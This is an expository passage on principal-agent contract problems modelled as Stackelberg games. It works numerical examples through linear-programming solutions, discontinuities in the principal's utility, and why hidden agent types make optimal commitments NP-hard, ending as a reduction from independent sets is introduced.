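# Principal-agent problems as Stackelberg games: how hard optimal strategies are to compute, and why learning is used instead

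## How is a principal-agent problem a Stackelberg game?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, needs another party, the agent, to act on her behalf, and the agent has interests of his own. Examples include shareholders and managers, insurers and drivers, and brands and the influencers who post about them. The principal cannot dictate the agent's behaviour and often cannot see it, but she can set terms in advance, such as a bonus or a schedule of inspections. The agent then does whatever suits him best under those terms. Economists have studied such problems since around 1970 under the name of contract theory. Computer scientists joined them in the 2000s, asking how much computation it takes to find the best terms.

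A principal-agent problem has the structure of a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and a second player, the follower, observes it and responds in his own interest. *Multi-Principal Competition for an Exclusive Agent* (Briceño-Arias, Hernández-Santibáñez and Moreno-Garrido, 2026) describes the principal and agent as playing a Stackelberg game in which she offers a contract, he accepts or rejects it, and if he accepts he chooses an action. The principal's problem of setting terms is therefore an optimisation problem that contains a second one, the agent's. Computers can solve some versions quickly, but others are NP-hard, so no fast method works on every instance unless P = NP. Researchers often cite this hardness when they train software to find good terms by trial and error.

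### Leader and follower

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described the game in 1934 in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht*, a book about markets with few sellers. In a simple example, two firms produce the same good at no cost, and its price is 4,000 minus their total output. If both choose their outputs at the same time, each makes about 1,333 units and earns about 1.78 million. Suppose instead that one firm, the leader, fixes its output first and the other sees it before choosing. When the leader makes q units, the follower's most profitable reply is (4,000 − q)/2. The leader can predict this reply, so it chooses q = 2,000 to maximize its own profit. The follower then makes 1,000 units, and the leader earns 2 million to the follower's 1 million. The firms have the same costs and the same knowledge of the market, so the difference in profit is due entirely to the order of moves.

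In general, the leader picks a commitment $x$ from a set $X$, and the follower, having seen $x$, picks an action $a$ from a set $A$. Write $U(x,a)$ for the leader's utility and $V(x,a)$ for the follower's. An action that maximises $V$ for the given $x$ is a best response. The leader's problem is

$$\max_{x \in X} \; U(x, a^*(x)) \quad \text{where} \quad a^*(x) \in \arg\max_{a \in A} V(x,a).$$

A commitment that solves this problem, together with the follower's best response to it, is a Stackelberg equilibrium. Mathematicians call the nested form bilevel optimisation. The problem is difficult because $x$ affects the leader's utility both directly and through the follower's response, as *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization* (2025) notes for contracts. A slightly higher bonus usually only costs the principal slightly more money, but at certain values the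 agent switches to a different action and the principal's utility jumps. A function with such jumps is awkward to maximise even when $U$ and $V$ are simple.

In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm began the study of how hard optimal commitments are to compute. They illustrated the value of commitment with a two-by-two game in which the leader chooses the row and the follower chooses the column. The first number in each cell is the leader's utility, and the second is the follower's.

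| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the players move simultaneously, the leader plays Top because it gives her one unit more than Bottom in either column. The follower knows this and plays Left, so she gets 2. If she instead commits to Bottom, the follower's best response is Right, and she gets 3.

She can do better still with a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over her rows. If she plays Top with probability $p$, the follower expects $p$ from Left and $1-p$ from Right, so he plays Right as long as $p$ is below one half. The leader's expected utility is then $4p + 3(1-p) = 3 + p$, which rises with $p$ and reaches 3.5 at $p = 1/2$.

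At $p = 1/2$, however, the follower is indifferent, since he expects 1/2 from either column. If he chose Left, the leader would get only 1.5. If he always broke ties against her, she would have no optimal commitment. She could get 3.49 with $p = 0.49$ or 3.499 with $p = 0.499$, and could keep getting closer to 3.5 without reaching it. The usual definition therefore has the follower break ties in the leader's favour, which makes $p = 1/2$ optimal. The assumption matters little here, because a leader who doubts it can play Bottom slightly more often and lose a negligible amount. It matters more in games where two actions give the follower equal utility under every commitment and the leader cares which he picks. She then cannot make him prefer one of them by changing her commitment, so her payoff depends on the tie-breaking rule.

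### A contract as a commitment

The standard model of contract theory is the hidden-action model, also known as moral hazard. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the version used here. The agent has $n$ actions. Action $i$ costs him $c_i$ and leads to outcome $j$ with probability $q_{ij}$, and outcome $j$ gives the principal a reward $r_j$. She sees the outcome but not the action, so a contract is a list of payments $t_1, \dots, t_m$, one for each of the $m$ outcomes. Under limited liability, no payment can be negative. Let $R_i = \sum_j q_{ij} r_j$ be the expected reward of action $i$ and $T_i = \sum_j q_{ij} t_j$ the expected payment for it. The agent's expected utility is $T_i - c_i$ and the principal's is $R_i - T_i$.

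Dütting and colleagues work through an example with three actions and three outcomes. The entries in the middle columns are probabilities.

| | Outcome 1 (reward 0) | Outcome 2 (reward 1) | Outcome 3 (reward 7) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 |

Suppose the principal offers 0, 1 and 3 for the three outcomes. If the agent takes action 2, his expected payment is 2, or 1 after his cost. If he takes action 3, his expected payment is 8/3, or 2/3 after his cost, so he takes action 2. The expected reward from action 2 is 4, so the principal keeps 2 on average after paying the agent.

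The principal's best contract pays 3 for outcome 3 and nothing otherwise. Paying for outcome 2 hurt her because that outcome is three times as likely under action 2 as under action 3, so the payment rewarded lower effort. Under the new contract, actions 2 and 3 both leave the agent with 1/2, a tie like the one in the two-by-two game. He breaks the tie in her favour by taking action 3, and she keeps 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. If she had offered a little less than 3, he would have preferred action 2 and she would have kept about 2.5.

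The correspondence between the two models runs item by item:

| Stackelberg game | Hidden-action contract |
|---|---|
| Leader, follower | Principal, agent |
| Commitment $x$ | List of payments $t$ |
| Set $X$ of allowed commitments | All lists without negative payments |
| Follower's action $a$ | Agent's action $i$ |
| Follower's utility $V(x,a)$ | $T_i - c_i$ |
| Leader's utility $U(x,a)$ | $R_i - T_i$ |

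The agent's right to refuse can be modeled as one more action with no cost and no payment, like action 1 in the example. Many economists instead write it as a participation constraint, which requires the contract to give the agent at least his reservation utility, the amount he could get elsewhere. Either way, the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, describes as giving her all of the bargaining power. A model in which the two sides negotiated the contract would not be a Stackelberg game.

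Without limited liability, the example would be trivial for risk-neutral players, who care only about expected money. The principal could charge the agent 4 in advance and let him keep every reward. Action 3 would then leave him with 6 − 2 − 4 = 0 and any other action with a loss, so he would choose action 3 and the principal would keep the entire surplus of 4. Limited liability rules out this charge, which someone who needs an employer probably could not afford.

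Building on work by James Mirrlees, Holmstrom already wrote the problem in nested form in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). The principal maximises her expected utility over payment rules and actions, subject to the constraint that the action maximises the agent's expected utility. Holmstrom's statement that a solution exists also assumes the tie-breaking convention, given in a footnote, that an indifferent agent chooses the action the principal prefers.

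Economists at first handled the inner problem with calculus, replacing the condition that the agent's utility is at a maximum with the condition that its slope is zero. Mirrlees showed that this is generally invalid, since the slope can also be zero at points that are not the maximum. Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, instead fixed an action and found the best way to get the agent to take it. When the agent's utility separates into a part for money and a part for effort, this is a convex program, an optimisation problem in which any local optimum is also a global one. In the model of Dütting and colleagues, the problem for each action is a linear program.

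### Agents with private information

So far the principal knows what each action costs the agent. Often she does not, because the agent has a hidden type, meaning private information about his costs, abilities or preferences. Economists call this adverse selection.

Suppose that in the example half of all agents are as described, while for the other half action 3 costs 1.5 instead of 2. Consider only contracts that pay for outcome 3 alone. If the principal could tell the two types apart, she would pay the ordinary agent 3 and the more able one 1.8, and keep 4 on average. With one payment for everybody, her best choice is 2. The ordinary agent then settles for action 2, the able one takes action 3, and she keeps about 3.67. One commitment now produces two best responses, and she has to weigh them by their probabilities. If type $\theta$ occurs with probability $\mu(\theta)$ and responds with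 $a^*_\theta(x)$, she maximises

$$\sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\, U_\theta(x, a^*_\theta(x)).$$

A Stackelberg game with this objective is a Bayesian Stackelberg game.

She could also ask the agent for his type and let the terms depend on his answer. His answer is only useful if he has no reason to lie. *Interacting mechanisms* (Forges, Koessler and Salamanca, 2024) summarises Roger Myerson's 1982 model of the general principal-agent problem, which addresses this. Each agent has a type and a private action, the principal may have actions of her own, and she can commit in advance to any scheme of questions, instructions and decisions. In a direct mechanism, the simplest kind of scheme, every agent confidentially reports a type, and the principal then chooses her own action and privately recommends an action to each agent. The mechanism is incentive compatible if honesty and obedience are best responses,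 so that no agent gains by lying, ignoring the recommendation, or doing both.

Myerson's revelation principle states that no scheme is better for the principal than the best incentive-compatible direct mechanism. Suppose that each type of agent plays some scheme as well as he can. The principal can instead ask the agent for his type, play his part exactly as he would have played it, and pass on the resulting instruction. If he could gain by lying to her, he could also have gained by imitating another type in the original scheme, which contradicts the assumption that he was already playing it as well as he could. The principal therefore needs to search only direct mechanisms, and Myerson showed that this search is a linear program when there are finitely many types and actions.

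This model has two familiar special cases. *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms in Principal-Agent Problems* defines pure moral hazard as the case in which the agent has no private information, and pure adverse selection as the case in which his only decision is whether to participate.

Myerson's principal picks from a finite list of actions, and this shuts out ordinary contracts, since a payment can be any non-negative number. Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Principal-Agency*, removed the restriction. In their extension the principal's choice $x$ can come from an infinite set with further design constraints on it. The utilities below show, for a single agent, how two problems fit the model:

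- In a contract problem, $x$ is the list of payments. An agent of type $\theta$ who takes action $i$ gets $\sum_j q_{ij} x_j - c_i(\theta)$, and the principal gets $\sum_j q_{ij}(r_j - x_j)$.
- In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, $x$ is a mixed strategy, with probability $x_s$ on the leader's action $s$. The follower gets $\sum_s x_s v_\theta(s,a)$ and the leader $\sum_s x_s u_\theta(s,a)$, where $v_\theta$ and $u_\theta$ are the entries of the payoff table for type $\theta$.

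In both cases, each player's utility is linear in $x$ once type and action are fixed. An algorithm can therefore treat a contract and a randomised patrol schedule as the same sort of object. However, the model lets the principal ask for the agent's type before she chooses $x$. A leader who must commit to a single $x$ for all types, as in the formula with $\mu(\theta)$, faces an additional constraint that greatly affects computation.

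### Where the match is imperfect

The classic principal-agent and Stackelberg models differ in what the first mover does and what she observes. In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) point out that the principal in contract theory generally takes no action in the game herself and only pays the agent. She usually cannot observe the agent's action, only an outcome that depends on both that action and chance. In a classic Stackelberg game, the leader acts, makes no payments, and can observe the follower's action.

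Researchers disagree about how much the agent's hidden action matters. *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* (2022) treats repeated contracting as a special case of repeated Stackelberg games, while *Learning Optimal Contracts* (2023) separates the two because the principal cannot observe the agent's action. Both positions are defensible, depending on whether the game is played once or repeatedly. In a single round with known probabilities and costs, the principal commits before the agent acts, so what she sees afterward cannot change her commitment. Hidden action then enters only through the set $X$, since payments can depend only on outcomes. Over many rounds, a principal who does not know the agent's costs has to infer them from what she observes, and she learns less from a noisy outcome than she would from the action itself.

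Even in a single round, the smaller set $X$ lowers her payoff. If she could see the action in the three-action example, she would pay 2 for action 3 and nothing for any other action, and keep 4 instead of 3.5. Holmstrom calls this a forcing contract, and gives an example in which the loss comes from the agent's dislike of risk. A repairman's effort determines how long, on average, a machine runs before it breaks down. If the owner could observe effort, the best arrangement would be an effort of 1 for flat pay of 1/4. When she sees only the running time, pay has to rise with it, so the repairman bears risk, and his effort falls to 1/2. Joint welfare, with the repairman's utility counted at half weight, drops from 3/4 to 9/16.

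Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study a leader who can both commit to a strategy and promise payments. In one of their games, the leader gains more from using the two together than from using them separately. The follower's actions are in the rows this time, and the leader's utility is again listed first.

| Follower's action | Leader plays Top | Leader plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
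| Middle | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| Right | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader plays Bottom, the follower plays Middle, and she gets 0. She would like him to play Left, but Right is at least as good for him whichever action she takes, so only a payment can make Left more attractive than Right. She also needs to play Top with some probability to steer him away from Middle. So she plays Top with probability 1/3 and promises him 1 unit if the outcome is Bottom and Left. Each of his three actions now gives him 2/3, he breaks the tie in her favour, and she gets 1/3. She cannot get more than 0 by committing to a mixed strategy alone or by using payments alone. Employers and governments routinely use both, setting rules and buying things themselves while also paying wages and subsidies.

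### What commitment requires

In every example above, the leader would gain by changing her action after the follower has responded. Once Stackelberg's follower has settled on 1,000 units, the leading firm would earn 2.25 million by cutting its output to 1,500. The leader who committed to Bottom would get 4 by switching to Top once the follower has chosen the right-hand column. The principal whose agent has delivered outcome 3 would rather keep the 3 units she promised. A follower who foresaw such a reversal would respond differently from the start, and the leader would lose her advantage. To commit, the leader therefore needs something that prevents the reversal, such as a court that enforces the contract, a factory too costly to undo, or a reputation she values more than the gain.

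The follower must also observe the commitment and believe it. If the strategy is mixed, he must know the probabilities without seeing the draw. If he saw which row the leader had drawn before he moved, randomising would gain her nothing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider mixed commitments reasonable where followers can observe the leader's behaviour over a long period but not her action on the day. A smuggler who has watched a border post for months is in this position.

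The formula assumes that the leader can predict the follower's response, so she must know $V$, or at least the probability of each type, and he must maximise $V$. It also assumes that the follower cannot commit first. An agent who could bind himself to reject any offer below some figure would become the leader.

### Hardness and learning in plain terms

The difficulty of finding the best commitment in practice depends on how fast the number of computing steps grows with the size of the problem. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. For a contract problem, the input is mostly the table of probabilities, with $n$ rows and $m$ columns. At a size of 100, an algorithm whose number of steps is the cube of the size needs a million steps, which a laptop completes almost instantly, while one that tries every subset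 of 100 items needs about $10^{30}$ steps, far more than any current computer could complete in a useful amount of time.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed proof of "yes" is quick to check. One example is whether a network of a thousand people contains twenty who all know one another. Checking a proposed group of twenty takes 190 look-ups, one for each pair, but finding such a group may take an enormous search. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

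Researchers prove a problem NP-hard by reduction. They start from a problem already known to be NP-hard, such as the one about acquaintances, and give a fast procedure that turns every network into a game. In that game, the leader can get a payoff above a certain amount exactly when the network contains the group in question. A fast algorithm for optimal commitments would therefore also answer the question about networks. Such a proof concerns the worst case, so it rules out a fast algorithm that is correct for every game but leaves open whether the games that arise in practice are easy.

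It also leaves open whether a fast algorithm can come close to the optimum. An algorithm's approximation factor is the share of the optimum that it guarantees on every instance. In the three-action example, the best contract that gives the agent a fixed share of the rewards earns the principal 3 out of a possible 3.5, or 86 per cent; the factor is the lowest such percentage over all instances. For some problems, called APX-hard, even guaranteeing a certain percentage below 100 is NP-hard.

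Many learning methods, which work from experience of the game, are described in terms of Markov decision processes (MDPs). In an MDP, a decision-maker repeatedly observes the current state, picks an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. If the probabilities and rewards are known, computing such a policy takes polynomial time. If they are unknown, reinforcement learning can be used instead. A learner tries actions, records the results, and shifts its policy towards actions that have led to higher rewards. When a principal fixes her terms over many periods, the agent's problem of how to respond is an MDP, and a learner can take his place.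 A second learner can then search over the principal's terms, but every change it makes alters the rewards from which the first is learning. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of learners that share an environment in this way.

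## When can the optimal strategy be computed quickly?

The agent may switch to a different action as the principal varies her terms, which complicates her problem. She can avoid this difficulty by considering his actions one at a time. For each action, she finds the best commitment under which he takes it, and she then keeps whichever of these commitments gives her the most. Each search is a linear program (LP), the maximisation or minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints, which computers can solve in polynomial time. With 100 actions and 100 outcomes, she has 100 LPs of 100 variables each, which a laptop can solve in seconds.

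### One linear program for each action

Grossman and Hart used this approach for contracts in 1983, and Conitzer and Sandholm used it for mixed strategies in 2006. In the table, $u(s,a)$ and $v(s,a)$ are the leader's and follower's utilities when she plays $s$ and he plays $a$. The right-hand column gives the version for players who care only about expected money.

| | Mixed strategy (Conitzer and Sandholm) | Contract (Grossman and Hart) |
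|---|---|---|
| Response she wants | Follower's action $a$ | Agent's action $i$ |
| Variables | Probabilities $x_s$ | Payments $t_j$ |
| Objective | Maximise $\sum_s x_s u(s,a)$ | Minimise $\sum_j q_{ij} t_j$ |
| He prefers this response | $\sum_s x_s v(s,a) \ge \sum_s x_s v(s,a')$ for every other $a'$ | $\sum_j q_{ij} t_j - c_i \ge \sum_j q_{i'j} t_j - c_{i'}$ for every other $i'$ |
| Allowed commitments | $x_s \ge 0$ and $\sum_s x_s = 1$ | $t_j \ge 0$ |

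For a fixed action $i$, the contract program minimises the expected payment $T_i$. This also maximises the principal's utility $R_i - T_i$, because the expected reward $R_i$ depends only on the action.

Both programs work for the same reason. Let $X_a$ be the set of commitments under which $a$ is a best response. The agent's utility is linear in the commitment, so each comparison with another action cuts the set $X$ along a flat surface, and $X_a$ is a region with flat sides. Within that region the principal's utility is linear too. Every commitment has at least one best response, so the regions together cover $X$, and

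$$\max_{x \in X} U(x, a^*(x)) = \max_{a \in A} \; \max_{x \in X_a} U(x,a).$$

The left side is the original problem, with its jumps. On the right side, the inner maximisation is an LP, and the outer one takes the largest of $n$ numbers.

The equation depends on the convention that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour. An LP solution can leave him indifferent between the action she wants and another. If the other action were better for her, he would take it under this convention. But the same commitment would also satisfy the constraints in the other action's LP, so that LP must have a higher optimum, and she would have chosen its solution instead. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use this argument to show that the best solution across all the LPs is always consistent with the convention.

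In the two-by-two game with rows Top and Bottom, the method needs two LPs. To make the follower play Left, the leader maximises $1 + p$ subject to $p \ge 1 - p$, which gives $p = 1$ and a utility of 2. The LP for Right gives $p = 1/2$ and the utility of 3.5 found earlier. Because this utility is higher, she chooses $p = 1/2$.

### The three-action example in full

In Dütting and colleagues' contract example, actions 1, 2 and 3 cost the agent 0, 1 and 2 and bring the principal expected rewards of 0, 4 and 6. Action 1 always leads to outcome 1. Action 2 leads to outcome 2 or outcome 3 with probability 1/2 each, and action 3 leads to outcome 2 with probability 1/6 and outcome 3 with probability 5/6.

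To get action 1, the principal can pay nothing at all. She then receives nothing either, so her utility is 0.

To get action 2, she has to make it at least as attractive as the other two:

$$\tfrac12 t_2 + \tfrac12 t_3 - 1 \ge t_1, \qquad \tfrac12 t_2 + \tfrac12 t_3 - 1 \ge \tfrac16 t_2 + \tfrac56 t_3 - 2.$$

The second inequality simplifies to $t_3 - t_2 \le 3$. Because $t_1$ cannot be negative, the first inequality requires an expected payment of at least 1, the cost of the action. Paying 2 for outcome 3 and nothing otherwise gives an expected payment of exactly 1, as does any other split of the 2 units between outcomes 2 and 3. The principal's utility is then 4 − 1 = 3.

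To get action 3, the principal must reverse the comparison with action 2, so that $t_3 - t_2 \ge 3$. She must therefore pay at least 3 for outcome 3, which occurs with probability 5/6, so the expected payment is at least 2.5. Paying 3 for outcome 3 and nothing for the others reaches this minimum and leaves the agent with 1/2, so he has no reason to prefer action 1.

| Action | Expected reward | Smallest expected payment | Best contract | Principal's utility |
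|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0, 0, 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.5 | 0, 0, 3 | **3.5** |

The last row is optimal. Action 3 costs the agent only 2, but the principal must pay an extra 1/2 in expectation to keep him from choosing action 2. This extra payment is sensitive to the numbers. If action 3 cost him 2.1, the principal would have to raise the payment for outcome 3 to 3.3, and her expected payment would rise by 0.25, two and a half times the increase in his cost.

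The optimal contract pays only for the outcome that best distinguishes action 3 from action 2. Outcome 3 is 5/3 times as likely under action 3 as under action 2, while outcome 2 is only 1/3 times as likely. Dütting and colleagues note that this rule holds whenever the agent has two actions, or two actions plus the option of doing nothing for a reward of zero. With more actions, the principal may need to pay for several outcomes, because an outcome that distinguishes her target action from one alternative may not distinguish it from another. She never needs to pay for more than $n - 1$ outcomes, because an LP of this kind has an optimal solution with at most one positive variable for each comparison between the target and another action.

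An optimal contract can pay the agent less for a better outcome. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) gives an example with six outcomes, in order of increasing reward, for which the optimal payments are roughly 0, 0, 0.15, 3.93, 2.04 and 0. The agent earns most for the third-best outcome and nothing for the best. The principal can prevent this by requiring that payments never fall as rewards rise. This adds $m - 1$ linear constraints, so each program is still an LP, though she may earn less.

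### Which actions a contract can bring about

Some of the LPs may have no solution, because no contract makes the corresponding action a best response. Suppose that the agent in the example had a fourth action, which leads to outcome 2 with probability 1/3 and to outcome 3 with probability 2/3, at a cost of 1.6. These probabilities are halfway between those of actions 2 and 3, whose average cost is 1.5. Under any contract, the fourth action therefore gives him 0.1 less than the average of what actions 2 and 3 give him. At least one of those two is better for him, so he never chooses the fourth action, however much the principal pays. If it cost 1.4 instead, the contract that pays 3 for outcome 3 would make him choose it.

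In 1991, Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz stated the general rule that an action is implementable (some contract makes it a best response) unless a mixture of the other actions produces the same outcome probabilities at a lower average cost. The example shows why such a mixture rules an action out. Conversely, if no contract makes the action a best response, the LP's constraints contradict one another. By LP duality, some weighted sum of those constraints is then impossible to satisfy, and the weights describe the lower-cost mixture.

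The rule holds with or without limited liability. If a contract with negative payments brings about an action, the principal can add the same amount to every payment until none is negative, and the agent will still rank his actions the same way. Limited liability can therefore make an action more expensive for her to bring about, but not impossible.

If payments must never fall as rewards rise, fewer actions are implementable. Under the corresponding rule in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, a cheaper mixture of other actions now rules an action out even if the mixture's outcomes are better, meaning the mixture is at least as likely to reach every level of reward. Without that requirement on payments, unimplementable actions are often rare. *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) considers outcomes with several parts that succeed or fail independently, and finds that almost every action is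 implementable because a mixture of such actions rarely has independent parts.

### Jumps in the principal's utility

The LPs avoid the jumps in the principal's utility by treating each action separately. The jumps become visible when she varies a payment directly. Suppose that she pays only for outcome 3 in the three-action example:

| Payment for outcome 3 | Agent's action | Agent's utility | Principal's utility |
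|---|---|---|---|
| 1.99 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| 2.99 | 2 | 0.495 | 2.505 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 3.01 | 3 | 0.508 | 3.492 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.333 | 2.667 |

Lowering the payment from 3 to 2.99 costs the principal about one unit, while raising it by the same amount costs her less than 0.01.

The two players' utilities always add up to $R_i - c_i$, the surplus from the agent's action, which is 0, 3 and 4 for the three actions. The agent's utility has no jumps, because he switches actions where the old and new ones are equally good for him. The surplus jumps from 3 to 4 when the payment reaches 3, so the principal's utility jumps by 1 there.

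Wang, Dütting and colleagues (2023) prove in *Deep Contract Design via Discontinuous Networks* that this pattern is general. The principal's utility consists of linear pieces, one for each action, with possible jumps where they meet, and the best contract always lies on the edge of a piece. If it lay in the interior, she could lower some payment slightly without changing the agent's action and keep the difference. The optimum is therefore typically right next to a drop in her utility. In the six-outcome example above, the optimal contract leaves the agent indifferent between all of his actions, so a small error could lead him to choose any of them.

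This is a problem for any method that improves a contract in small steps. A principal who starts with a payment of 2.9 raises her utility by paying less, so she keeps cutting the payment until it reaches 2. Her utility there is 3, and she never discovers that a payment of 3 would give her 3.5. If she starts at 1, small changes have no effect, because the agent keeps choosing action 1. If she starts at 4, cutting the payment leads her towards the optimum, but going one step past it lowers her utility by a full unit.

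Fitting a smooth curve to past results is no safer. If a principal has earned 3 by paying 2 and about 2.67 by paying 4, a straight line between these points predicts earnings of about 2.83 at a payment of 3, where the true figure is 3.5. Standard neural networks built from ReLU units have the same weakness because they compute continuous functions made of linear pieces. They can approximate a jump only by a steep slope, so their errors tend to be largest near the jumps, where the best contract lies. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a network in which each linear piece can have its own height.

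Even with the exact method, a small error in the inputs can greatly reduce the principal's utility. Suppose she believes that action 3 costs the agent 1.99, when it really costs 2. The solution to her LP is then to pay 2.97 for outcome 3, from which she expects to earn about 3.53. But the agent takes action 2 instead of action 3, and she earns about 2.52. An error of half a per cent in one cost therefore loses her 28 per cent of the best possible utility.

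Here she can protect herself by paying a little more for outcome 3, but not by raising the payment for outcome 2. If she adds 0.01 to that payment, the difference between the two payments falls below 3, the agent switches to action 2, and the principal earns about 2.5. With a linear contract, which gives the agent a fixed share of every reward, raising the share slightly is always safe. For contracts in general, Dütting and colleagues report a weaker guarantee, that any contract can be changed in some directions without her utility dropping much. A principal who does not know the agent's costs and probabilities has to find those directions from experience.

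### Committing to strategies and payments together

A leader who can both choose a strategy and promise payments still needs only one LP for each of the follower's actions. Anshul Gupta and Sven Schewe proved in 2015 that this problem is solvable in polynomial time, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld give a simple proof. Their proof adds one variable $P$ to Conitzer and Sandholm's program, representing the expected payment if the follower takes the action $a$ that the leader wants. One variable is enough because paying for any other action would only make that action more attractive to the follower. The objective becomes $\sum_s x_s u(s,a) - P$, and $P$ is added to the follower's payoff from $a$ in every constraint that compares $a$ with another action.

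In their game with the follower's actions Left, Middle and Right, let $p$ be the probability that the leader plays Top and $P$ her payment to the follower. To get the follower to play Left, she maximises $2 - 3p - P$ subject to $P \ge 2 - 4p$ and $P \ge 1 - p$. The best solution is $p = 1/3$ and $P = 2/3$, which gives her 1/3. The LPs for Middle and Right have optimal values of 0 and −1/3, so 1/3 is the most she can get from any combination of strategy and payments.

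If the leader can commit only to a single action, she does not need an LP. For each cell of the payoff table, she calculates the payment needed to get the follower to choose that cell's action, which is the most he could get against her action minus his utility in that cell. She subtracts this payment from her own utility in the cell and picks the cell with the highest result. This takes time proportional to the number of cells, and no correct algorithm can be faster by more than a constant factor, since each has to read the whole table.

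### Could a faster method replace linear programming?

Any method that finds optimal mixed strategies to commit to can also solve a large class of linear programs, namely those whose variables are probabilities or shares that add up to one. For example, a farmer wants the cheapest feed that is at least 20 per cent protein. She can mix maize, which is 10 per cent protein and has a price of 2, with soya, which is 40 per cent protein and has a price of 5.

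This becomes a game if the leader chooses between maize and soya, and the follower accepts or complains. The follower gets 0 for accepting. For complaining, he gets 10 if the feed is maize, which falls short of the protein requirement by 10, and −20 if it is soya, which exceeds the requirement by 20. The leader loses the price of the feed if he accepts and 100 if he complains. If she plays soya with probability $y$, he accepts if $10(1-y) - 20y \le 0$, that is, if $y \ge 1/3$. Her optimal commitment is $y = 1/3$, at an expected cost of 3, and this is also the cheapest mixture that meets the protein requirement. Each further requirement, such as a minimum of fibre, gives the follower one more way to complain. The same construction works for any feasible LP of this class, so a much faster algorithm for finding optimal commitments would also solve those LPs much faster.

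Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the polynomial-time guarantee for LPs, known since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, allowed more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the problem had more digits. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) lists the existence of such an algorithm for optimal contracts as an open question. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released one for linear programming in general on 24 November 2026. Since an optimal contract can be found by solving $n$ LPs, this also answers the question for contracts.

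### What the method requires

The principal must list every action, outcome, cost and probability, and solve one linear program for each action. The method runs in time polynomial in the length of this list, but the list can be impractically long. For example, if the agent can carry out any combination of 30 tasks, he has about a billion actions.

The commitment must also have a simple form. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and Rashti, 2025) studies a principal who announces $k$ lists of payments without saying which one will apply. The agent judges each action by whichever list is worst for him. In one example with four actions, the principal earns 1 with a single list, 10/9 with two and 4/3 with three. To find the best $k$ lists for a given action, she must divide the agent's other actions into $k$ groups and use one list to deter each group. With a single list, or one for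 each of the other actions, there is only one way to divide them, and linear programs solve the problem quickly. The problem becomes NP-hard once the number of possible divisions grows faster than any polynomial.

The method also assumes a single agent who acts once. If there are two agents, they respond to each other as well as to the principal, so she has to predict an equilibrium between them instead of one agent's best action. An agent who acts over many steps chooses a plan, and the number of possible plans usually grows exponentially with the number of steps.

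Finally, the principal must know the agent's type. If the agent could be one of several types and she must offer them all the same terms, she has to fix an action for each type and solve a separate LP for every combination of actions.

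## Why does not knowing the agent's type make the problem hard?

When all types get the same terms, the principal needs one linear program for each pattern of responses, which assigns an action to every type. With $n$ actions and $\tau$ types there are $n^\tau$ patterns. If there are three actions, two types give 9 patterns, ten types give 59,049, and fifty types give about $7 \times 10^{23}$.

### Nine programs for two types

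Suppose again that half of the agents in Dütting and colleagues' three-action example are more able and can carry out action 3 at a cost of 1.5 instead of 2. The table shows the most the principal can earn on average from each pattern if she offers every agent the same contract.

| | Able agent takes action 1 | Able agent takes action 2 | Able agent takes action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent takes action 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
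| Ordinary agent takes action 2 | 1.5 | 3 | **3.75** |
| Ordinary agent takes action 3 | impossible | impossible | 3.5 |

The best contract pays 0.25 for outcome 2 and 1.75 for outcome 3. It earns the principal slightly more than the 3.67 she could get by paying only for outcome 3. Two patterns are impossible because any contract that leads the ordinary agent to take action 3 also leads the able agent to take it, since he can do it more cheaply.

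When there are few outcomes, nearly all patterns are impossible in this way, and the principal need not check them one by one. *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang, 2020) uses the fact that the best contract lies at a corner, where as many conditions hold with equality as there are outcomes. With fifty types, the example has 150 comparisons between pairs of actions, plus three conditions that keep the payments from being negative. The best contract satisfies three of these 153 conditions with equality, so it is one of at most 585,276 candidates, which a computer can check quickly. The problem can therefore be hard only if there are many types and many outcomes.

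### A reduction from independent sets

Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method finds the leader's best mixed strategy against a follower with hidden types, even if the follower has only two actions. The long list of patterns had not proved this, since a cleverer method might have avoided the list. Their proof is a reduction from INDEPENDENT-SET, the problem of deciding whether a network contains $K$ vertices with no two joined by an edge, such as $K$ people who are all strangers to one another.

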